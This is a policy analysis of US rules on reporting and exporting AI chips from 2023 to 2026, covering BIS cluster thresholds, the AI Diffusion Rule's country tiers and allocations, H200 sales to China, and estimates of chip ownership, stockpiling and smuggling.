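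The rule applied to US citizens and permanent residents, to individuals located in the United States, and to organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. It did not limit reporting to clusters in the United States. The law firm Winston & Strawn, in *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports*, pointed out that the rule did not mention subsidiaries. Unlike a branch, a subsidiary is a separate company, often formed under the law of another country, so it was unclear whether a US company would have to report a cluster that its subsidiary owned abroad.

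BIS also listed the topics that its follow-up questions had to address: training activities and their security, ownership of the models' parameters, test results, and other information on safety or national security. These topics were mainly about models and did not include the location or capacity of each cluster, which the order had required owners to report. BIS could still have asked about both, because the list was not exhaustive.

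In September 2024 BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. The range was wide even though BIS had sent out a mandatory survey on the subject eight months earlier.

### Three holdings under the definition

A company with 150,000 H100s in boxes in a warehouse would have a combined 16-bit capacity of about 1.5 × 10^20 operations per second, well over the threshold. But the chips would not be a cluster under either definition, because no network connects them. The order's interim definition describes machines already connected in a data centre, although the order also refers to a "potential" large-scale cluster, which might seem to include unbuilt ones.

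The proposed rule would have done slightly better here, because it required companies to report their plans for the next six months. A company that intended to install its chips in the spring would have had to report them in the winter. It would not have had to report a stockpile that it was holding in reserve or had no date for installing.

Suppose a company has two sites a few hundred miles apart, with 60,000 H100s at each. Under the order, each site counts separately, so the company's total of 120,000 chips is irrelevant. Each site has a capacity of 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits, which is not reportable, but 1.2 × 10^20 at 8 bits, which is.

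Under the proposed rule, the two sites could count as one cluster if a fast enough link connected them, depending on what kind of networking the rule covers. The text of the regulation refers to "data center networking", which might mean only the network inside a building. In the notice's request for comments on the threshold, BIS wrote only "networking", which would include a link between cities. Without a fast link, the sites would remain separate, as under the order.

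Neither the order nor the proposed rule explained how to treat joint possession, which left unclear who would have to report a shared cluster. Suppose three companies each keep 40,000 H100s in the same building. If their networks are separate, there are three clusters, each below the threshold even at 8 bits. If the companies connect the networks, there is one cluster of 120,000 chips, which is reportable at either bit length, but no single company owns it. Both documents also left unclear whether the "possessor" is the company that owns the chips, the one that runs the building or a customer who has rented the whole cluster for a year.

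Each of the three companies could reasonably conclude that it did not possess a reportable cluster, so the cluster would go unreported, or all three could report it. BIS could have caught duplicates by comparing addresses, as long as it asked for them.

Government clusters were another unclear case. Other laws exempt defence users explicitly, but the order's paragraph on clusters had no exemption for government, defence or intelligence. The order did exclude AI used in national security systems from a separate instruction to prepare guidelines for testing AI models. As worded, the cluster duty therefore covered a defence contractor with a large enough cluster of its own, even if all the work on it was military. It is less clear whether a federal agency was one of the "organizations or entities" that had to report, because the order uses a separate term for agencies when giving them instructions.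 BIS did not address the point in the proposed rule, although it made clear that universities and research centres could be covered.

### Arguments over the rule

Most of the industry comments accepted that the government could collect this information but objected to how BIS planned to do it. BIS had estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year across all companies, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) called this a vast underestimate and asked for reports to be due once or twice a year, with 60 days to answer questions. *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked for annual reports only, because each would require work from lawyers and from the staff who run computing infrastructure, test models and forecast customers' demand.

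These estimates cover the whole rule, and the questions BIS listed were about models. Declaring a cluster's existence, location and capacity would take far less work. In 1998, BIS's predecessor estimated that a notice about the export of one powerful computer would take 52.5 minutes. The hours required are therefore a weak objection to reporting clusters, but a more serious one to reporting on models every quarter.

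CCIA, the Chamber and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) all said that BIS had not made clear whether companies had to keep reporting a cluster that was already on record and still running. CCIA suggested that the owner simply confirm that it was still running. This would have suited a record of holdings quite well, since BIS would have known which clusters still existed without collecting the same details every quarter.

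CCIA and SIIA also asked for a consistent way of measuring computing power. Both recommended the principles of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but these concern the computation used to train a model. Neither association asked whether capacity should be measured at 8-bit or 16-bit precision, although the size of a reportable cluster depended on this.

The rule also raised security concerns because it required companies to send notices by email. SIIA warned against sending an encrypted file in one email and its password in another, since anyone who gained access to the inbox would have both. It suggested a secure portal instead. All three associations wanted BIS to protect the reports from freedom-of-information requests. BIS had said it would treat the reports as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which prohibits publication unless the President decides that withholding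 the information would be contrary to national defence.

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology policy think tank, saw value in collecting data on the AI industry but argued that computing power was a poor measure of a model's risk. A model trained with less computation can be more dangerous than one trained with more, so the center proposed thresholds based on performance. This criticism is reasonable for the model threshold but doesn't apply to the cluster threshold, because a cluster has no model performance to test until someone trains a model on it.

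The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) called on BIS to withdraw the rule, describing it as burdensome and an abuse of the Defense Production Act. A speaker from South Carolina had raised the legal objection before the rule existed, at a hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives, citing a letter in which the attorneys general of 20 states argued that the order's reporting requirements lacked legal authority. The speaker argued that the act exists to secure critical goods in a war or national emergency, that the country was not at war, and that the new powers had no natural end because AI would not go away.

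BIS could reply that the act expressly allows it to collect information for studies of industry. This reply is stronger for clusters than for safety test results, because asking which companies have certain equipment is similar to what BIS normally asks in its industrial surveys, which typically cover production, supply chains and investment. But BIS normally uses those surveys to assess a particular sector, and here it proposed to collect quarterly reports with no end date.

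Chaudhry supported the rule and wanted it to go further. He asked BIS to create a registry of large groups of chips that recorded the individual processors. Data centres would report the types and numbers of their chips, and chipmakers would report large purchases, so that BIS could compare the two. He took his definition of a large group from the order, so chips in a warehouse would not have been registered as a group. BIS would still have learned of them from the purchase reports, because a chipmaker records a sale whether or not the buyer installs the chips.

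### The revocation and what remains

President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, through Executive Order 14148. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new administration's policy. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* called the fate of the proposed rules uncertain.

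BIS does not appear to have finalised the reporting rule. The policy database AGORA lists it as not finalised in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), but that entry relies on a copy of the text from November 2024. A proposed rule is not binding, so companies have no duty under it even if BIS has not formally withdrawn it.

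US owners therefore appear to have no general federal duty to report the chips they hold at home. Exporters must still state the aggregate TPP of the AI chips they seek a licence to export, but this requirement covers only chips leaving the country. The revocation did not repeal the Defense Production Act, so BIS could send another mandatory survey and ask about stored chips as well as working clusters, as long as Congress keeps the act's information powers in force. BIS would first have to know which companies to ask.

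## Limits on how much computing power could be exported, 2025 to early 2026

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how much AI computing power most countries could accumulate. Under earlier export controls, whether a chip needed a licence depended on how fast it was. The new rule also took into account how much a buyer or country had already received. BIS never enforced the rule. In January 2026 BIS set different limits for sales to China, and two months later the Commerce Department withdrew a draft that would have covered more of the world.

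### Three groups of countries

Under the Diffusion Rule, exporters needed a licence to send any chip in 3A090.a, the upper band of controlled chips, to any country. The chances of getting one, or of qualifying for an exception, depended on where the buyer was and where its parent company had its headquarters. The law firm Perkins Coie sorts the countries into three tiers in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

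Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based there could buy any number of chips without a licence once they had signed a certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips to companies from outside the tier. The exporter had to send BIS the certificate only if the buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

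Tier 3 consisted of Macau and 22 countries under US arms restrictions, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS would normally refuse licences for exports to these places, as before. Every other country was in Tier 2, including India, Switzerland, Poland and Singapore. The new limits on quantity applied mainly to this group. For example, a Brazilian company with a data centre in Germany could not use the Tier 1 exception, because its headquarters were in a Tier 2 country.

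### Small orders and related buyers

The Low Processing Performance exception let buyers outside Tier 3 receive up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) each calendar year without an export licence. BIS considered this well below what a developer needs to train the most advanced models. At 40% utilisation, 1,700 H100s would take more than four and a half years to complete 10^26 operations, the training threshold for the same rule's controls on model parameters.

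The limit applied to everything the buyer received under the exception from all exporters combined. One exporter cannot see another's sales, so the buyer had to certify that it had not already reached the limit. The exporter had to email a copy of the certificate to BIS within 30 days of shipping. For a shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s, the exporter also had to notify BIS beforehand. A buyer that reached the annual limit had to report this itself.

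For shipments of fewer than 200 H100s, BIS would have learned the buyer's name but not necessarily the quantity. The certificate, as reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required only a general description of the goods and their export class. Export filings could have supplied the quantity. *New BIS License Type C75* (2025) announced a code for these shipments in the Automated Export System, the US database of export declarations. BIS could have used the code to identify the small orders and total them by recipient. But the exception also allowed re-exports from one foreign country to another, which companies do not normally declare in the US system.

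Adding up orders by recipient also requires knowing which recipients belong to the same group. The regulation defined the recipient as the "ultimate parent entity", so a group with twelve subsidiaries shared one allowance of 1,700 H100s. In its explanation of the rule, BIS instead defined the recipient as the entity that owned the chips, which could have given each subsidiary its own allowance. Under the regulation's definition, BIS would have had to trace each name on a certificate to its parent. That definition left unclear how to treat a joint venture owned equally by two companies, and it did not combine companies that only shared an investor.

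The allowance reset each January, so a buyer could have received 1,700 H100s in December and another 1,700 a few weeks later. The total could have reached about 5,100 over the three years for which BIS set national limits.

### National allocations

For larger orders to Tier 2, BIS gave each country an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. It would normally approve licences until a country reached its allocation and then refuse them. A country could double its allocation to 1.58 billion TPP, or about 100,000 H100s, if its government gave the United States assurances about protecting the chips. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the two limits as 50,000 and 100,000 "advanced GPUs" (graphics processing units, such as the H100).

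Every licence application needed a purchase order or similar contract, and BIS would generally license only the quantity ordered. Licences would normally last a year. These conditions made it harder for a company to reserve part of a country's allocation for chips it had no firm plan to buy.

BIS intended the allocations to let Tier 2 countries develop any model "short of the frontier". But the limit applied to each country as a whole, so one buyer could in principle have received all of a country's allocation. A single cluster of 50,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would complete 10^26 operations in about 58 days. BIS could have refused the licences needed to build such a cluster, but the allocation alone would not have prevented it.

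The allocation was also the same for every Tier 2 country, whatever its size. India and Iceland would each have started with 50,000 H100s, although India has more than 3,000 times as many people.

Two other routes appear to have been outside the national total. BIS planned to calculate the total from licences, and small orders under the exception did not need a licence. Thirty unrelated buyers in the same country, each taking 1,700 H100s, would have received 51,000 in one year, more than the country's three-year allocation.

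A separate exception covered chips sent to private companies for development, production or storage, including storage in a warehouse before delivery to the final user. BIS stated that these shipments did not count towards the national limits. The companies had to record how many chips entered and left each facility and update the record at least every six months. The exception set no maximum quantity or storage period, and did not require companies to send these records to BIS routinely.

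### Larger allowances for approved data-centre operators

Companies that wanted more chips could apply to become data-centre validated end users. Once the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had vetted them and approved their security, they could receive chips without a licence for each shipment. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that these chips did not count towards the host country's allocation.

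A company based in Tier 1 could apply for universal status, which let it build data centres anywhere outside Tier 3. The company, its parents and its subsidiaries could together place no more than 25% of their total AI computing power outside Tier 1, and no more than 7% in any one country outside Tier 1. A US company also had to keep at least half of that total in the United States.

Suppose a US company owned 400,000 H100s. It could place up to 200,000 outside the United States, including up to 100,000 in Tier 2 countries, with no more than 28,000 in any one of them. If it bought another 100,000 for its American sites, the limit for each Tier 2 country would rise by 7,000. BIS could check these percentages only if it knew the company's worldwide total, including the chips in the United States.

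Other companies outside Tier 3 could apply for national status, which covered one company in one country. The limit rose over time.

| Quarter | Limit per company and country, million TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
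| 2026, third | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all four | 5,064 | 320,000 |

All of these limits are multiples of 15,825, which is almost exactly the total processing performance (TPP) of an H100, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) probably started with round numbers of H100s. BIS described the limits as about twelve months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. Several companies could hold national status in the same country, each with its own limit, so three of them could together have had 960,000 H100s by 2027.

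In return, operators had to send BIS a record of their current inventory twice a year, including the dates on which they had received the chips. Those with national status also had to list their current customers. A separate report, due each February and August, covered chips bought, transferred and installed, as well as losses, failures and resales. It had to include chips "transferred but not yet installed". The 2023 order and the proposed reporting rule had both left such chips out of their definitions of a cluster.

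The second report also had to cover total computing power in every country outside Tier 3, including the United States. A US company with universal status would therefore have told BIS how much AI computing power it had in the United States, which no general federal rule required. The requirement to report chips installed at each facility was less clear. It can be read as leaving out Tier 2 countries, even though the limits applied there. This may have been a drafting mistake.

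Operators had to keep records for five years and allow on-site reviews. Applicants for national status had to explain how they would show that chips were still in the approved country. For example, the rule suggested measuring how long a chip took to exchange messages with nearby secure servers, since a long delay can mean the chip is far away.

### Arguments over the limits, and the end of the rule

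BIS argued that existing controls left too many ways for chips to reach China, citing public reports that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. A worldwide licence requirement would let BIS see where chips were going and who would use them. National allocations would reduce the risk of diversion by limiting how many chips entered a country, and would give large buyers a reason to seek approved status, which came with inventories and inspections.

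The case for the inspections was stronger than the case for the allocations. An allocation limits how many chips can be diverted only if it is close to what local users need. Fifty thousand H100s might have been too few for India but could have left a large surplus in a small country with few data centres. Approved operators had to account for their chips no matter how many they were allowed.

The companies that would have had to comply objected. Export Compliance Daily reported that NVIDIA called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and a threat to innovation and economic growth worldwide. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, urged the incoming Trump administration to withdraw it. The National Foreign Trade Council supported efforts to address security concerns but worried that BIS had written the rule outside the normal process.

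Part of the disagreement was about cost. BIS expected about 800 additional submissions and estimated that a licence application would take just under 30 minutes, or about 400 hours in total if every submission were a licence application. But that figure covers only paperwork. Approved operators also had to meet security standards comparable to those for sensitive US government data and have an outside assessor certify them every year. For a company that did not already meet those standards, complying would have cost far more than the paperwork.

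The tiers also gave allied governments a reason to object. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in Tier 1, so a company in France could buy chips freely while a company in Poland or Portugal faced limits, although all three countries are in NATO and the EU's single market.

Critics also argued that the rule would help the competitors it was meant to hold back, because countries that could not get enough American chips might buy Chinese ones and build their data centres around them. The seriousness of this risk depended on whether Chinese manufacturers could make enough competitive chips for export as well as for buyers at home. BIS tried to discourage such purchases by requiring approved operators to eliminate their dependence on advanced Chinese chips, but this requirement would not have affected a buyer that had given up on American chips altogether.

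Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS also promised a replacement. The limits were therefore never tested in practice, and nobody knows whether BIS could have kept accurate totals.

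### H200 sales to China, January 2026

Under a rule published in the Federal Register (2026), BIS began on 15 January 2026 to consider some applications to sell advanced chips to China case by case instead of normally refusing them. To qualify, a chip had to have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS named NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that qualified.

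The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100 but faster memory, and the 2023 formula did not include memory speed. The new TPP ceiling was more than four times the 4,800 threshold for the upper control band.

Under the rule, when an exporter applied for a licence, the total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau could be no more than half the total that US customers had received for use in the United States since the product first went on sale there. If US customers had received one million H200s, for example, China could receive up to 500,000, ten times the number of H100s that the Diffusion Rule would have allocated to India. A chip made only for China would have no allowance under this condition, because US customers would have received none.

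This limit had no fixed maximum and rose with every sale in the United States. It applied to China and Macau as a whole, so one Chinese company could have received all the chips if BIS approved the licences. The rule did not explain how an exporter would know what others had sent. A company selling servers with H200s would need figures from NVIDIA and competing server makers to show that combined exports were below the 50% limit.

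The exporter also had to show that sales to China would not delay US customers' orders or take manufacturing capacity from them, and certify that the chips were not for military use. The chips had to ship from the United States, because BIS would still normally refuse shipments from other countries.

Before export, each shipment had to be tested in the United States by an independent laboratory with a US headquarters and no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. The laboratory had to confirm that the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed did not exceed the figures in the licence application. It could test a representative sample from each batch rather than every chip. The tests would show whether a shipment contained the right type of chip, but not where the chips went afterwards or how many the buyer already had.

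BIS also asked who would use the chips remotely. The application had to list any intended cloud customers located or headquartered in China, Macau or six other countries, including Russia and Iran. The buyer had to describe how it would screen customers and keep out prohibited ones, such as military users. This gave BIS information about use as well as ownership, but only at the time of the application. A cloud company's customers can change daily, and the rule did not require regular updates to the list or regular reports on the buyer's inventory. BIS said it would routinely check the certifications by whatever methods it considered appropriate.

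### The draft withdrawn in March 2026

The January rule covered only sales to China and Macau. The Commerce Department was also drafting rules for exports more generally, but it withdrew the draft in March 2026. The draft reportedly set thresholds at 1,000 and 200,000 GB300s, an NVIDIA product that is newer and much faster than the H100, and provided for on-site inspections. Because the draft was never published as a rule, exporters did not have to follow it.

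A threshold stated as a number of GB300s is easier to understand than one stated in millions of TPP, but it needs a conversion table for every other chip. It can also be ambiguous. NVIDIA's GB300 combines two accelerator chips with one general-purpose processor, so 1,000 GB300s could mean 1,000 or 2,000 accelerators, depending on what the drafters counted. A threshold in aggregate TPP would avoid this ambiguity.

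### Shipments and current holdings

A buyer's current holding can differ considerably from what exporters have shipped to it:

current holding = chips held at the start + chips received − chips sold or moved away − chips lost or scrapped

Suppose companies in a Tier 2 country had 8,000 H100s at the end of 2024. Over the next three years, BIS licenses another 30,000, of which exporters deliver 24,000. The companies sell 5,000 to buyers abroad and scrap 1,000 that have failed. They now hold 26,000 chips, but a count of licences would give 30,000 and a count of shipments 24,000.

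The Diffusion Rule mixed these measures. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined a national allocation as a "cumulative installed base", which suggests the chips a country has in use. It also said that chips would stop counting once their owner had lost, scrapped, moved or resold them. But it planned to track totals against the allocations by adding up the licences it had granted since the start of 2025, excluding chips exported earlier. It set up a public table showing each country's installed-base allocation beside the TPP "licensed to date". In the example, BIS would have recorded 30,000 chips and would have had no regular source of information about the 6,000 that never arrived or the 6,000 that later left.

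Another difficulty is that subtracting chips reported as lost would give their owner room under the limit to replace them, whether they were broken, mislaid or in the hands of a smuggler. An authority that only wants to count working chips can reasonably leave out all three. If it also wants to know where chips have gone, it needs a separate record of the losses and some evidence of what happened.

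The 2026 limit on sales to China is based on shipments to US and Chinese customers, not on the chips they still hold. Chips that US customers scrapped years ago still increase China's allowance, while the A800s, H800s and H20s that Chinese companies already own do not reduce it. BIS can apply such a limit using sales records alone, which is simpler than inspecting data centres. But if two Chinese companies each ordered 10,000 H200s, the limit would treat the orders identically even if one company already had 100,000 older chips and the other had none.

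Only the approved operators under the Diffusion Rule would have had to report both the chips they received and the chips they still had. Companies that re-exported chips to them also had to report quantities twice a year, so BIS could have compared the two sets of figures. For example, if suppliers had reported delivering 20,000 chips and the operator had reported 300 failures and no other changes, an inspector should have found 19,700. If the inspector had counted only 19,200, the operator would have had to explain the missing 500.

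## Stockpiled, diverted and untraced chips, 2022 to 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, publishes *AI Chip Owners*, one of the fullest public estimates of who owns the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten used this dataset to work out how much capacity an owner could hide from an international agreement. By their account, Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Most of the 3.36 million probably belong to ordinary companies that Epoch does not list individually, so the figure does not show that millions of chips are missing.

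### Twenty million H100-equivalents

Koopmanschap and Barten call the units chips, but their figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. The newsletter *Weekly*, citing the New York Times, reports that Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the same date. The newspaper relied partly on Epoch, so its figure helps confirm the unit but is not independent evidence of the amount.

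Epoch AI's figures for individual companies also add up to 15.7 million in that unit. It estimates that the five largest US data-centre companies, or hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), held 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025. Most of the remaining identified capacity belongs to CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and the AI developer xAI.

| Owner, end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents | Share of total |
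|---|---|---|
| Five US hyperscalers | about 14.3 | 71% |
| CoreWeave | about 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI | about 0.55 | 3% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | 1.12 | 6% |
| All other owners | 3.36 | 17% |

Google alone had about 5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Nearly 4 million of these (confidence interval 3.1 to 4.5 million) came from processors it designs itself.

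How large a chip holding appears depends heavily on the unit used to measure it. Epoch AI compares chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, which makes an A100 equal to about a third of an H100, while newer chips count for more than one. Epoch estimates that about 100,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, gave a data centre in Texas about 250,000 H100-equivalents. If a reporting rule counted only the number of chips, a company with 10,000 A100s would appear to have twice as much as one with 5,000 Blackwells, although the second would have about four times the computing capacity.

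Knowing who owns chips also does not tell an authority where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch had traced only 15% of the world total, or about 3 million H100-equivalents, to specific facilities. Ownership does not show who uses the chips either. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 but rented nearly all of them, so the dataset lists them under companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

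These figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025. If it kept growing at that rate, it would have reached about 45 million by the end of September 2026.

### How Epoch assigns chips to owners

Epoch did not follow individual chips from the factory to a data centre. It worked mainly from company accounts. To count NVIDIA's chips, Epoch AI starts with the revenue the company reports from AI computing hardware, then divides that revenue among chip models using NVIDIA's comments to investors. It then estimates an average price for each model:

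chips sold = revenue from the model ÷ average price

The result depends heavily on the assumed price per chip. Epoch attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the H100 and H200 outside China. That would be 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or about 5 million at $25,000. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million chips for $100 billion by October 2025, though he may have rounded these figures.

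Huang also said NVIDIA had shipped the equivalent of 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by then. His figures allow a rare check on the method. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million of the older chips, slightly too many, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15% too few. Epoch suggests it may have assigned too much revenue to the older generation or set the Blackwell price too high.

Most of the sales estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have 90% intervals whose upper bound is about twice the lower bound. Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for NVIDIA and least confident in those for Amazon's own chips, which rely heavily on indirect evidence. It does not subtract scrapped chips, but expects this to make little difference because most of the stock is recent.

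Dividing the chips among owners adds more uncertainty. NVIDIA has repeatedly disclosed that its largest cloud customers provide about half its data-centre revenue, but it has not published each customer's share. Epoch AI takes the individual shares from financial analysts and adjusts them to fit other evidence. For example, if Meta had kept its 2024 share of about 11%, its NVIDIA purchases would have fallen as a proportion of its capital spending in 2025, while it was investing heavily in AI. Epoch considered this unlikely and raised the share to about 13%.

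Large customers also get discounts, so their share of the chips is higher than their share of the revenue. If hyperscalers account for a share *h* of purchases and receive a discount *d*, each dollar they spend buys more chips than the average dollar by a factor of

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d).

With half the purchases and a 10% discount, the factor is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06.

CoreWeave disclosed in a 2025 filing for its stock-market listing that it had 250,000 graphics processors and 360 megawatts of power capacity at the end of 2024. Epoch used those figures to infer which chip models CoreWeave had. At least dozens of smaller companies, often called neoclouds, also rent out AI chips, but they may never have published comparable figures. Epoch could not assign roughly a quarter of all NVIDIA computing capacity to an owner, and it thinks neoclouds may own most of that quarter.

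The "untraced" group also includes known owners such as Tesla, which reported having 120,000 H100-equivalents for AI training in September 2025. Epoch AI includes businesses that buy their own chips, research organisations such as the US national laboratories, and government-supported projects outside the United States. Around 15% of NVIDIA's 2025 AI sales went to these projects, but companies own most of them, and many of those companies may be neoclouds.

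### Chips bought but not yet running

Even an accurate list of owners would not show how many chips are in use. NVIDIA normally records a sale when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, often a company that builds servers. The chips may then spend weeks or months in assembly, transport or storage before somebody switches them on.

Epoch uses earlier sales to estimate the effect of installation time. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were operating if chips take one quarter to install, or about 12 million if they take two. An authority that counted only connected clusters, as the US order of 2023 would have done, could therefore have missed 20% to 40% of the stock.

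A shortage of power or finished buildings can lengthen the delay. Epoch believes that by the end of 2025 CoreWeave had bought chips for data-centre capacity due to open in early 2026. It puts the number awaiting power at 79,000, but its own totals of about 497,000 chips deployed and 520,000 owned differ by only 23,000. Its description of the calculation also implies a lower number. Epoch assumes that CoreWeave bought chips in advance for about 40% of the 145 to 200 megawatts it would add that quarter, which is roughly 30,000 chips at about 2.2 kilowatts each. All these figures come from a model, and CoreWeave did not disclose how many chips it had in storage.

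Keeping chips idle is expensive, which limits how long a company will do it for commercial reasons. To check its CoreWeave estimate, Epoch assumes that an H100 rents for $2 an hour and is in use 80% of the time. At that rate, an idle chip would cost its owner about $14,000 a year in lost rent, more than half its purchase price in 2025, and 100,000 idle chips would cost about $1.4 billion a year. Because idle chips are so expensive, Epoch assumes that CoreWeave shortened the gap between buying and installing chips as it grew. A government or a company that fears losing access to chips may accept the cost.

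Makers and sellers also hold stocks. NVIDIA's inventory at the end of 2025 was worth $21 billion, about 30% of its recent quarterly sales, and Epoch does not include it in the ownership totals. Epoch's estimates cover only finished accelerators, so they also leave out memory and unassembled dies that manufacturers hold. The estimates include spare chips that data-centre operators have bought to replace failures, but do not list them separately.

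Buyers have the clearest reason to stockpile when they expect new export controls. Public sales figures show roughly how much Chinese companies bought before a restriction, but not how much they stockpiled. While the A800 and H800 were legal to export, China accounted for about 19% of NVIDIA's data-centre sales. Chinese buyers then imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the US required a licence for them in April 2025. At about $12,000 each, this would be 1.5 million chips, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents.

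NVIDIA's sales do not clearly show a rush for the H20 before the restriction. The chip brought in $4.6 billion in the spring quarter of 2025, about 13% of NVIDIA's revenue from computing hardware, and China's share of revenue had been similar in 2024. However, limited supply could have held back a rush, and buyers could have stored more of the chips they received without ordering more.

Stockpile estimates based on orders can also greatly overstate what buyers hold. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, cites reports that Chinese entities had ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, when NVIDIA reportedly had 700,000 in stock. If delivered, the orders would have been nearly twice Epoch's estimate of everything Chinese companies had bought through official channels. But NVIDIA had not begun shipping H200s to China when its fiscal quarter ended that month.

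### Estimates of chips smuggled to China

Official sales figures for China exclude chips smuggled there in violation of US export controls. The best-known early estimates of smuggling come from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In October 2023, it estimated that buyers linked to China could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried (CNAS, 2023). It based this on possible routes through other countries and how easily a buyer could obtain chips there.

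Gregory Allen, a policy researcher, told a US House committee in 2025 that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of NVIDIA chips before October 2023. His industry sources said large operations were under way by early 2024. He also cited journalists at The Information who had interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of transactions worth more than $100 million.

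In a 2025 working paper for the same think tank, CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up about 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%. They describe the result as a distribution of possible outcomes, not a total of confirmed cases.

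The main calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells:

chips sold in a year = number of sellers × chips per seller

Epoch later reused these inputs, with 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. Multiplying the geometric midpoints, about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each, gives roughly 118,000 chips. There is some direct evidence for the number of sellers, since journalists had found 70 to 100 distributors or shops advertising controlled chips. The number of chips per seller is much less certain, because some sellers handled a few dozen a month while others described orders of hundreds or thousands.

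Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimated that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch combined an estimate based on Chinese sellers with another based on known or alleged diversions. It used Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with different plausible values for each uncertain input.

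| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 chips | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 chips | 110,000 to 751,000 |
| Epoch AI | to end of 2025 | about 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

For the second method, Epoch listed public allegations of smuggling from 2024 and 2025, totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated claims and for chips that may not have reached China, then scaled up the result to account for undetected smuggling.

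A rough calculation shows that the estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling assumed to be detected. Using the midpoints of Epoch's ranges for the two largest cases reduces the alleged total to about 190,000, and Epoch's allowance for inaccurate reporting reduces it further to about 150,000. If investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling, the full amount is about 600,000. If they detect 80%, it is about 190,000, and if they detect 10%, it is 1.5 million. Epoch's simulation produced a similar range for this method, from 180,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 530,000.

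Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch chose a median of 25%, drawing on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that the rate should be higher than for drugs because catching one repeat offender can expose earlier shipments. Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, but a note gives 10% to 60%. The higher limit mainly affects the low end of the smuggling estimate, where it allows for the possibility that most smuggling is already known.

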